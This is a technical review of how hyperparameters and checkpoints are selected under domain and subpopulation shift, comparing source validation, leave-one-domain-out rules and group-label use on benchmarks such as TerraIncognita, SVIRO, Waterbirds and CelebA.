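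Suppose a method starts with ordinary training and switches on an invariance penalty later, as IRM usually does. Early checkpoints rely on the low frequency and score about 85% on the sources and 10% on the target. If the penalty works, later checkpoints rely on the high frequency and score 75% on both. Source validation keeps an early checkpoint from every run, so the second stage can only use target labels to choose among models with about 10% target accuracy. Any rule that picks checkpoints by source accuracy fails in this way if training passes through the spurious solution first, or if it reaches a good model early and then drifts towards the spurious feature.

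A third domain would solve the problem only if the low frequency agreed with the label less than 75% of the time there. At 50% agreement, for example, the early checkpoint would score 50% and the later one 75%, so validation would correctly pick the later one. Above 75% agreement, it would wrongly pick the early one.

### Training on the third domain instead

Developers with labels from another domain could add them to the training data, and the extra variety might help more than better hyperparameters would. The same objection arises in work on group robustness, where some researchers train on the validation labels. The WILDS comparison does not show which use of the labels is better, because the fourth hospital was excluded from training under both rules. A full test would include a model trained on all four hospitals and selected by source validation.

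Some of the clinical results support the objection. In another artificial shift, Zhang and colleagues added noise to patients' admission weights, and the noise's average depended on the outcome. The strength of this dependence was 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three training regions, 0 in the validation domain and −1 in the target. ERM scored 0.388 with source selection and 0.446 with selection on the validation domain. When the training strengths were 0, 1 and 2, so that one training region resembled the validation domain, ERM scored 0.556 with source selection. The comparison is imperfect, since the strength in another training region also rose from 1.5 to 2, and the paper's text gives smaller differences between regions than its results table.

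The hospital calculation supports the opposite view. If three training hospitals have b = 1, a third-domain hospital of equal size has b = 0.25, and ERM trains on all four, it puts a weight of roughly 0.73 on the stain, because using the stain still helps at three of the four. At a target with b = −0.5, this gives about 70% accuracy, compared with 80.2% when the extra hospital is used for validation. At a target with b = 0.75, training on the extra hospital is better, with 89.4% against 87.5%. A single unusual domain makes up a minority of the training data, but it is the only basis for selection when used for validation, which helps or hurts depending on whether it resembles the target.

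A developer can get some of both benefits by selecting hyperparameters on the third domain and then retraining the chosen configuration on the training and validation domains together. But nobody has checked the final model on an unseen domain, and the best settings may differ once the training data include the extra one. Holding out each domain in turn is leave-one-domain-out validation. Ye and colleagues preferred a fixed third domain partly because Camelyon17 already came with one. They also point out that with k training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation adds k − 1 times as many experiments, and that when k is small, each inner model loses a large share of its training data.

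The objection is much weaker when there are many domains. Adding iWildCam's 32 validation cameras to the training set would increase the number of training cameras by only 13%, and a random sample of 32 cameras represents new ones fairly reliably. On Camelyon17, adding the fourth hospital would increase the number of training hospitals by a third, and validating on it means using one hospital to represent all future ones.

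## A selection rule fixed in advance and tested on new datasets

Datasets with only three or four domains rarely have enough to reserve one for validation. A developer can still hold out each source domain in turn, hoping that configurations that perform well under those shifts will also perform well under a new one. In DomainBed this did slightly worse than pooled source validation on most datasets, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used only the average accuracy over the held-out domains. Another score might work better, such as one that penalises configurations whose accuracy varies a lot between domains.

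Zaveri tested scores of this kind against pooled source validation. The study is a single-author preprint that uses small models, but its design is unusually careful. Zaveri developed a selection rule on two datasets, then tested it unchanged on two others.

### A first attempt on PACS and product reviews

A preliminary study compared two scores under two search methods. One method was random search. The other was particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of trial configurations through the search space towards the best points found so far. Each search tried 100 configurations. One of the scores was pooled source validation, and the other was

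½ × (mean accuracy over held-out source domains) + ½ × (accuracy on the worst of them).

The datasets were PACS and a collection of 8,000 reviews from four product categories. Models classify each review as positive or negative. Zaveri repeated every search ten times for each target. The study's main measure is balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally however many examples it has.

With the swarm search, compared with pooled source validation, the domain-aware score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). The loss on the reviews was small but appeared in nine of the ten repetitions. About four-fifths of it came from electronics, where the domain-aware score never did better than pooled validation.

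Poor searching can't explain this. The swarm found configurations with higher source scores than random search did, for both scores and on both datasets, and the domain-aware searches used three times as many training runs. Zaveri then tried weighting the mean at 75% and the worst domain at 25%. Accuracy on PACS was 0.31 points higher than with pooled validation, but most of the gain came from the sketches, and accuracy was higher in only four of ten repetitions. On the reviews, accuracy was 0.41 points lower.

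### Designing the rule with target results in view

For the main study, Zaveri replaced the searches with a fixed pool of 64 configurations, spread evenly over six hyperparameters such as the learning rate, weight decay and dropout. Every rule chose from the same pool, so differences in the results could come only from the choice. On VLCS and Office-Home, which together have eight targets, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 configurations and used these results to design a rule with two steps:

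1. Rank the 64 configurations by pooled source validation and keep the top 16.
2. Train each of the 16 with every source domain held out in turn, and pick the one with the highest score R, the mean of the held-out accuracies minus their standard deviation.

Suppose one configuration scores 60%, 70% and 80% on three held-out domains and another scores 66%, 68% and 70%. The first has the higher mean, but its R is 70 − 8.2 = 61.8 and the second's is 68 − 1.6 = 66.4, so the rule picks the second. The shortlist prevents the rule from picking a configuration that is equally bad on every domain. Zaveri averaged all scores over three training seeds to reduce noise in the final test.

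The rule had achieved little even on the data that inspired it, so there was not much of an advantage to confirm on new datasets. Figures that Zaveri reports later imply an average gain of about 0.08 points over pooled validation on VLCS and Office-Home, with four wins and four losses.

### Fourteen new targets

Zaveri fixed the shortlist size and the score before training any model on the two confirmation datasets. These were TerraIncognita, with its four camera-trap locations, and SVIRO, which has synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each car model is a domain. For every target, Zaveri retrained both selected configurations on all the source data with five matched seeds. These are the average target accuracies:

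| Target | Pooled validation | Frozen rule | Difference (points) | Seeds where the frozen rule won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita, location 100 | 30.8% | 30.1% | −0.66 | 3 of 5 |
| TerraIncognita, location 38 | 20.4% | 23.2% | +2.73 | 5 of 5 |
| TerraIncognita, location 43 | 23.0% | 23.1% | +0.09 | 3 of 5 |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 22.0% | 21.6% | −0.38 | 2 of 5 |
| SVIRO, A-Class | 99.0% | 98.7% | −0.26 | 0 of 5 |
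| SVIRO, Escape | 98.6% | 98.0% | −0.65 | 0 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Hilux | 96.9% | 97.0% | +0.15 | 4 of 5 |
| SVIRO, i3 | 85.9% | 85.8% | −0.13 | 4 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Lexus | 98.2% | 98.1% | −0.07 | 4 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Tesla | 97.4% | 96.8% | −0.63 | 2 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Tiguan | 84.3% | 85.3% | +1.03 | 3 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Tucson | 95.2% | 97.8% | +2.55 | 4 of 5 |
| SVIRO, X5 | 93.7% | 89.4% | −4.27 | 1 of 5 |
| SVIRO, Zoe | 95.5% | 95.3% | −0.23 | 2 of 5 |

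The frozen rule gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. The planned average, which weights the two datasets equally, is +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better on five targets and worse on nine. If each target were a fair coin toss, nine or more worse results would occur about 21% of the time.

Whether the average is positive or negative depends on choices that have little to do with the rule. It is −0.05 points with all 14 targets weighted equally, −0.28 if only location 38 is left out, and +0.32 if only the X5 is left out.

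On all 14 targets, the rule picked a different configuration from pooled validation, with a higher R on the source data. The pooled winner is always on the shortlist and the rule picks the shortlisted configuration with the highest R, so a different choice must have a higher R unless the two tie. On nine of the 14 targets, the rule's choice had lower target accuracy than the pooled winner.

The interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good, and Zaveri does not claim that they are. On the development tasks, pooled validation had an average regret of 0.943 points. If its regret was similar on the new targets, the upper end of the interval corresponds to eliminating that regret entirely.

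Much of this uncertainty probably comes from training noise. When Zaveri retrained the same configuration with different seeds, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO. If the noise is independent between configurations, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points for a TerraIncognita target and 0.7 for a SVIRO target. Only the Tucson gain and the X5 loss are more than twice their standard error. On 11 of the 14 targets, the frozen rule won with some seeds and lost with others. For the overall average, seed noise alone gives a standard error of roughly 0.37 points, compared with about 0.42 implied by the published interval. More seeds would have made the test considerably more precise, but they would not have made the two datasets more representative.

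### High correlations and poor choices

The development tasks are the only ones for which Zaveri measured all 64 target accuracies, so they show how well each score ranks the whole pool:

| Score | Rank correlation with target accuracy, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Mean regret over the eight tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.063 |
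| Leave-one-domain-out mean minus standard deviation, no shortlist | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Holding out domains gave a better ranking on Office-Home and a worse one on VLCS. A developer would need to know which of these datasets the new problem resembles, and the difference could only be seen with target labels.

The correlations are also a poor guide to regret. A score could rank 64 configurations perfectly except for reversing the order of the best 16. Its rank correlation with target accuracy would still be 0.969, the same as the third score's on Office-Home, but it would select the 16th-best configuration. Most of a high correlation can come from ranking clearly bad configurations low, such as those with a learning rate far too low for a short training run.

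The regrets are somewhat inflated because Zaveri estimated each target accuracy from two training runs, and the estimate for the configuration that looks best out of 64 is probably too high by chance. The real loss from using pooled validation is therefore likely to be below 0.943 points, which leaves even less room for a better rule to improve on it.

### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Zaveri offers several explanations but says none of them is established. One is that the shifts between source domains may not resemble the shift to the target. A configuration that does equally well on three camera locations may not do well on a fourth with different animals and lighting.

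Another possible explanation is that leave-one-domain-out validation scores models trained on fewer domains than the final model. On TerraIncognita, the inner models train on two domains and the final model on three. On SVIRO, they train on eight and nine, a much smaller relative difference. If this difference were the main problem, the rule should have done better on SVIRO than on TerraIncognita, but it did worse. The results don't support this explanation, though they are too noisy to rule it out. On Office-Home, the inner models also trained on a third fewer domains than the final model, and their scores still ranked the pool almost perfectly.

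Noise is a third candidate. A standard deviation computed from three held-out accuracies is very uncertain, and picking the highest of 16 noisy scores favours lucky ones. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) used 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources. They trained four types of classifier on four sources at a time, estimated the AUROC by cross-validation, and compared the estimate with the result on the fifth source. Ordinary cross-validation on the pooled data overestimated the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.18 on average, depending on the classifier and the way of averaging. When they held out whole sources, the average error was at most 0.03 in either direction, but the errors varied more between test sources in seven of eight comparisons.

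Holding out whole sources is clearly the better way to estimate how well a model will work at a new hospital. For selecting hyperparameters, removing an overestimate that is the same for every configuration doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The extra noise from holding out whole sources, however, can change which configuration comes first. Leinonen and colleagues measured variation between hospitals but did not select hyperparameters, so their study does not show how much this noise harms selection.

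No rule based on source data can be right for every target. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* includes a short proof using two models that classify the same image differently. If the target consists only of that image, the better model is the one that classifies it correctly. Either model could be correct given the same source data, so any rule must fail in at least one of the two cases. Real targets are less arbitrary, and a rule can still do well on the shifts that usually occur. Whether it does must be tested, and the result depends on the datasets used.

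Zaveri tested only 18-layer networks pretrained on ImageNet, with most layers frozen and only 200 steps per training run. Larger networks or longer training could change which hyperparameters matter. The frozen rule also used more computation, with 7,584 training runs for selection against 2,688 for pooled validation. That makes the absence of a clear gain more informative, but nobody knows how pooled validation would have done with the same budget and, for example, more seeds per configuration. Zaveri also didn't test other kinds of rule, such as the one in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which blends source examples into an artificial validation set intended to be closer to the target.

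### Target outcomes in the design of a rule

The frozen rule needs no target data when it runs, but Zaveri designed it after looking at 512 target results, 64 for each of eight targets. If the paper had presented the accuracy on VLCS and Office-Home as its evidence, the result would have depended on target labels even though a reader who checked the code would have found none. Checking the selection procedure can reveal leakage from using target data to select a configuration, but not from using them to design the rule.

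A selection rule has its own settings, such as the shortlist size and the penalty weight, so designing one requires another round of selection. After the confirmation, Zaveri compared nine variants with pooled validation on all four datasets. The best was again the top-16 rule, with an average gain of 0.086 points, and seven of the nine did worse than pooled validation. Judging by the published intervals, each average has a standard error of about 0.3 points. If all nine variants were truly as good as pooled validation and their errors were independent, the best result would show an expected gain of about 0.4 points by chance. The variants often pick the same configuration, so their errors are correlated and the expected gain is lower. Even so, a researcher who tried nine such rules and published the best could easily have reported a gain that did not exist.

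Zaveri also tested choosing the rule that did best on three datasets and applying it to the fourth. Compared with always using pooled validation, this lost 1.857 points on VLCS and 0.251 on SVIRO, and gained about 0.2 on each of the other two, for an average loss of 0.425 points.

Training methods can have the same problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses as its case study RSC, the method that fell short of its published PACS accuracy in DomainBed. During training, RSC suppresses some of the network's features so that it has to learn others. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced RSC, compared three ways of choosing which features to suppress by their average accuracy on the PACS targets. Accuracy was 79.9% without suppression, 81.1% with random choice, 82.0% when suppressing the most active features, and 82.9% when suppressing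 those with the largest gradients. The paper's later experiments use the largest gradients and suppress 33.3% of features as fixed settings. Rerunning RSC with pooled source validation, as DomainBed did, removes target labels from the tuning but not any influence PACS had on the method's design.

Research on tabular data gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Tabular Data*, Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021) tested deep-learning models from several papers on eleven datasets, nine of which came from three of those papers, and tuned every model afresh on each dataset. In most cases a model did best on the datasets from its own paper. On datasets new to them, the models from those three papers were on average 10% to 14% worse than the best model, compared with about 3% for XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees. Shwartz-Ziv and Armon suggest that the original papers may have favoured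 datasets where their model worked well, or tuned more extensively on them. Faulty reimplementation is not the reason, because they could reproduce the published results on the original datasets.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) studied 36,000 trained models and found that tuning on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark. However, the same configuration was often best on both validation and test data, and the ranking of models hardly changed as long as all of them were tuned in the same way. This is expected when validation and test data come from similar distributions, because test labels then add little information beyond what validation labels provide. Under a distribution shift, test labels can add a great deal, and using them changed the ranking of the algorithms on TerraIncognita in DomainBed.

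Researchers can avoid the problem by designing the rule without target results. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* comes close to this with a rule that keeps the checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy and picks the one whose predicted probabilities are most reliable on source data. The researchers set the tolerance and the reliability measures on PACS source data, without target outcomes, but decided how to combine the measures only later. On Office-Home and TerraIncognita, the predicted probabilities improved slightly on the target, and accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The interval is calculated as if the 360 training runs were separate observations, but they cover only eight targets, so the uncertainty about new targets is larger.

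The alternative is to use target results freely during development and then confirm on other datasets, as Zaveri did. Zaveri used two datasets for development and two for confirmation, so the test could only detect large effects. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, did the same for tabular data on a much larger scale. They searched for good default hyperparameters on 118 datasets and evaluated them on 90 others, after removing any that appeared in both collections. For three widely used tree-based methods, the new defaults beat the standard ones, though on average they did not match tuning on each dataset separately. A test of this size isn't possible in domain generalisation, which has far fewer than 90 independent benchmarks.

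Readers must also trust that the researcher fixed the rule in advance. Zaveri documents the order of the steps but did not register the plan publicly. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) provides a template for such plans and reports interviews with machine-learning researchers who tried it. Several might have produced biased estimates of accuracy on new data if they had not kept to their plan.

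In the confirmation results, when the frozen rule chose a configuration that pooled validation had ranked second to eighth, it beat pooled validation on five targets and lost on three. When it chose one ranked ninth to sixteenth, it lost on all six. A plan fixed in advance guards against revising the rule to fit a pattern like this. Cutting the shortlist to eight would also lead the rule to make new choices, and when Zaveri tried this on the four datasets, the rule averaged 0.371 points below pooled validation.

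## Waterbirds and CelebA, where the validation set held the group labels

Holding out source domains helps only if the shifts between them resemble the shift to the target. Under subpopulation shift, where only the proportions of the groups change, a developer whose validation set has group labels can avoid this problem by choosing the hyperparameters that give the highest worst-group accuracy on it.

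Many methods that train without group labels still need them for choosing hyperparameters, though researchers often describe such methods as needing no group labels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two best-known benchmarks, most of the reported gain disappears when hyperparameters are chosen without group labels.

### Four groups in each dataset

Waterbirds consists of bird photos pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and models classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. CelebA consists of celebrities' faces, and models predict whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is the background in the first dataset and the person's recorded sex in the second. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured ERM's accuracy on each group:

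| Dataset | Group | Training images | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 95.1% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 89.1% |
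| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 47.2% |

The image counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), though its table mistakenly swaps landbirds with waterbirds and land backgrounds with water backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the Waterbirds training images but wrong on every waterbird on land. In CelebA, raising accuracy on blond men from 47.2% to 100% would add less than half a point to average accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy therefore barely favours models that handle these groups well.

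In the Waterbirds training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The validation set is unusual because, like the test set, it splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, the 1,199 validation images include about 140 waterbirds on land. A random sample of the same size from the training distribution would include about 14, and a developer would have to label almost 12,000 images from that distribution to get 140. The validation set therefore contains information about the shift even before anyone adds group labels.

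### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice (JTT), has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for T epochs.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each image in the error set λ times and every other image once.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM and use it as the final model.

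The second network therefore minimises

λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other training images),

and λ = 1 gives ERM.

The method relies on networks learning the spurious feature early. After a short first training run, the network classifies most landbirds on land correctly, and its errors include many birds on the wrong background. If T, the number of epochs in this first run, is too large, the network may memorise the training data and leave few errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high for T between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side.

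On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which implies that it contained about 257 images. With λ = 100, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% of the training data to about 16%.

About half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background does not mislead the model. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being the rarer class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit comes from giving the rarer class more weight. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT seems to work by roughly reweighting groups, and it matters little which images it picks within a group.

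JTT adds two hyperparameters, T and λ, to those of ERM. Liu and colleagues chose T, λ, the learning rate, the regularisation strength and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This gave T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on CelebA.

### Tuning for average accuracy instead

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens without group labels in the validation set. They tuned JTT and two other methods for average validation accuracy instead. One of these, CVaR DRO, trains at each step on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. The other, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. It pushes the first towards easy examples and gives more weight in the second to examples that the first finds hard. None of the three uses group labels in training. These are their worst-group accuracies on the test set:

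| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Every result tuned for average accuracy was lower. An experimenter who used group labels to tune ERM but not the three rival methods would therefore conclude that all three do harm. Using the labels to tune only the rivals would exaggerate their benefit.

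Liu and colleagues used the same validation group labels to tune ERM and JTT, and they mention in their abstract that JTT needs them. JTT also saves a lot of labelling, since on CelebA it requires group labels for the 19,867 validation images but not for the 162,770 training images.

Average accuracy fails as a selection criterion because models with good worst-group accuracy have lower average accuracy. On CelebA, the JTT model selected for worst-group accuracy has an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM. Selecting by average accuracy would rule out the JTT model, just as selecting by source accuracy rules out a strong invariance penalty on Colored MNIST. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training.

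### Smaller validation sets

To see how many group labels are needed, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on parts of each validation set:

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The caption in their paper places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.

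One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images. By the estimate above, about 14 of these show waterbirds on land. For a model that is 87% accurate on this group, the standard error is 9 points with 14 images, compared with about 3 points with the full validation set. Each of the 14 images changes the score by 7 points. One twentieth of the validation set has only seven images from this group, and the standard error rises to about 13 points.

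With so few images, a selector can reject a configuration that fails on most waterbirds on land, but it can't distinguish 84% from 87%. The good result with 119 images suggests that many candidate configurations were good, or that Liu and colleagues were lucky. They give one figure for each size and no measure of spread. On Waterbirds, a fifth of the labels gave a worse result than a tenth, so differences of about three points could easily be chance. On CelebA, the identical accuracies at three sizes probably mean that the same configuration was selected each time. The smallest CelebA set has 993 images but only eight or nine blond men, so its 82.2% accuracy is not good evidence that so few labels are enough in general.

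### Simple balancing with the same labels

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether specialised methods are needed if every method has the same validation labels. They compared JTT and Group DRO with ERM and four simple ways of balancing the data, which either subsample or reweight the classes or the groups. Group DRO here gives more weight to groups with higher loss. Subsampling discards images until all classes, or all groups, are as small as the smallest one. Reweighting draws images from small classes or groups more often. Of the four, only the two that balance groups require group labels in training.

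Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random configurations of each method on each of four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They ran every configuration five times and selected the configuration and epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy and reported how far the results fell. The last column below subtracts these drops from the four-dataset averages.

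| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets | Same average, selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Classes subsampled | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Classes reweighted | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
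| Groups subsampled | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Most surprisingly, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 12.9 points higher on Waterbirds and 32.5 points higher on CelebA than in Liu and colleagues' paper. JTT's original lead over ERM was 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 33.9 on CelebA, so a better-tuned ERM nearly eliminates it. On CelebA, the best ERM configuration used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, which was not among the three pairs Liu and colleagues tried. Other differences in implementation may also have contributed.

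JTT may have been at a disadvantage because each method was given the same number of configurations, as invariant risk minimisation probably was in DomainBed. On the image datasets, Idrissi and colleagues' grid has 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, so 50 draws cover up to half of ERM's grid and less than 3% of JTT's. Their JTT grid also starts at λ = 4, which excludes the setting where JTT reduces to ERM. On CelebA, JTT's result had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across runs.

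Subsampling the groups leaves only 224 training images on Waterbirds, yet it gave the best result there. It also depended least on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, it lost 1.5 points on average, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. Balancing worked less well on MultiNLI, where the best balancing method reached 69.6% and Group DRO reached 78.0%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI's spurious feature, a negation word such as "never", occurs in too few examples to justify discarding or downweighting most of the data.

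They conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training, and the table supports this. The best average is 63.1% without any group labels, 68.4% with them only in training, 76.2% with them only in validation, and 80.5% with them in both. But a developer with group labels for the training data could hold some of it out for validation, so having them only in training is an artificial case. Average accuracy is also a poor selection criterion here, and a better one that needs no group labels would make the labels less useful.

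### Training on the validation labels

Group labels in the validation set can also be used for training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose deep feature reweighting (DFR). They train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a subset of the validation set with equal-sized groups. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The only hyperparameter they tune is the strength of this penalty. They fit the layer on one half of the validation set, choose the strength on the other, and then refit the layer on both halves.

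This can work only if the network has learned the right features despite relying on the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on their own version of Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of an ERM network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained with no birds on the wrong background rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both ERM networks had learned the features for recognising birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

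With the new last layer, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. These figures are 6.2 and 7.2 points above Liu and colleagues' results for JTT, which used the same validation labels, but only for tuning. They are also close to Group DRO's (91.4% and 88.9%), which needs group labels for the whole training set. On the two text datasets, the lead over JTT was smaller, at 2.1 and 0.8 points.

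Kirichenko and colleagues list which group labels each method uses in training and validation. Their ERM baseline used none and scored 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA, so DFR's gains of 18.0 and 41.4 points over it partly reflect access to the labels. Compared with Idrissi and colleagues' ERM, which had the same labels for tuning, DFR's gains are 7.4 and 8.6 points. This comparison across papers is rough, but it is closer to comparing the methods with equal information.

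The result supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that anyone with group labels should train on them as well as tune with them. On Waterbirds, the validation set is especially useful for training because it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. In the hospital calculation, training on a third domain could be worse than validating on it, because that domain made up a minority of the data. DFR avoids this problem by fitting the last layer only on balanced data.

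### Worst-class accuracy

A developer without group labels still has class labels and can select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested this rule in a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, for which they trained over 10,000 models. On six of the datasets, they used several rules to decide when to stop training and compared each with an oracle that picks the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. These are the average losses in worst-group accuracy, in points:

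| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 19.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.8 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

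Most of the loss that Idrissi and colleagues found may therefore come from selecting by average accuracy rather than from lacking group labels. But the table covers only the choice of when to stop training. When Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to select hyperparameters, results were on average less than two points worse than with group labels. This average probably understates the loss where groups matter, because two of the 12 datasets have no attribute labels and the two selection rules are presumably the same there. The loss also varies between models, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA.

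The group accuracies in the first table imply that ERM is 86.7% accurate on blond people in CelebA and 97.1% on everyone else. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore works by favouring models that recognise more blond people, which tends to help blond men too. But it might miss a drop in accuracy on blond men, because they make up only 5.7% of the blond class. If accuracy on blond men fell by 20 points and nothing else changed, accuracy on the class would fall by 1.1 points.

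Selecting by worst-class accuracy can fail when both classes are equally hard. Suppose that 5% of the examples in each of two classes lack the spurious feature. Model A is 97% accurate on the common examples and 60% on the rare ones, while model B is 94% and 85% accurate. On each class, A scores 95.2% and B scores 93.6%, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose A, even though its worst-group accuracy is 25 points lower. If the validation set contained as many rare examples as common ones, as in Waterbirds, A would score 78.5% and B 89.5%, and the same rule would choose B. Whether class can stand in for group therefore depends on the proportion of rare examples in the validation set.

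In their main results, Yang and colleagues use no group labels in training or validation, and select by worst-class accuracy. JTT averages 60.1% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, almost the same as ERM's 59.9%. On CelebA it scores 48.3%, which is 9.3 points below ERM. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure average 57.8% and 52.9%, both below ERM. Even a good selection rule without group labels did not restore the gains these methods had shown when group labels were available.

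DFR has the highest average in this comparison, at 66.2%. Without group labels, it balances classes instead of groups. On Waterbirds it reaches 89.0%, while no other algorithm exceeds 77.5%. If Yang and colleagues fitted the last layer on the validation set, as in the original method, the even split of backgrounds in that set would explain this lead. Balancing the classes there also balances the groups, so DFR would have had the benefit of group labels without using any.

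Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which the usual results tables leave out. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. A chest X-ray model selected for worst-group accuracy might therefore find more patients with a disease but also raise more false alarms.

### Inferred groups

An algorithm can also guess the groups. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) train a network briefly and then compute how strongly each image's features occur together. These statistics reflect textures and colours more than the arrangement of objects. They cluster the images by these statistics, and each combination of cluster and class becomes a pseudo-group. They then train with Group DRO on the pseudo-groups, assign the validation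 images to the same clusters and select by accuracy on the worst pseudo-group. They report that worst-group accuracy on CelebA improved by 24.3 points.

They also found that earlier work had relied on group labels indirectly. Creager et al. and Sohoni et al., whose methods infer groups for training, reused hyperparameters that the original Group DRO paper had chosen using a validation set with true group labels. The V-REx experiments on Colored MNIST likewise reused settings that had probably been chosen with target labels.

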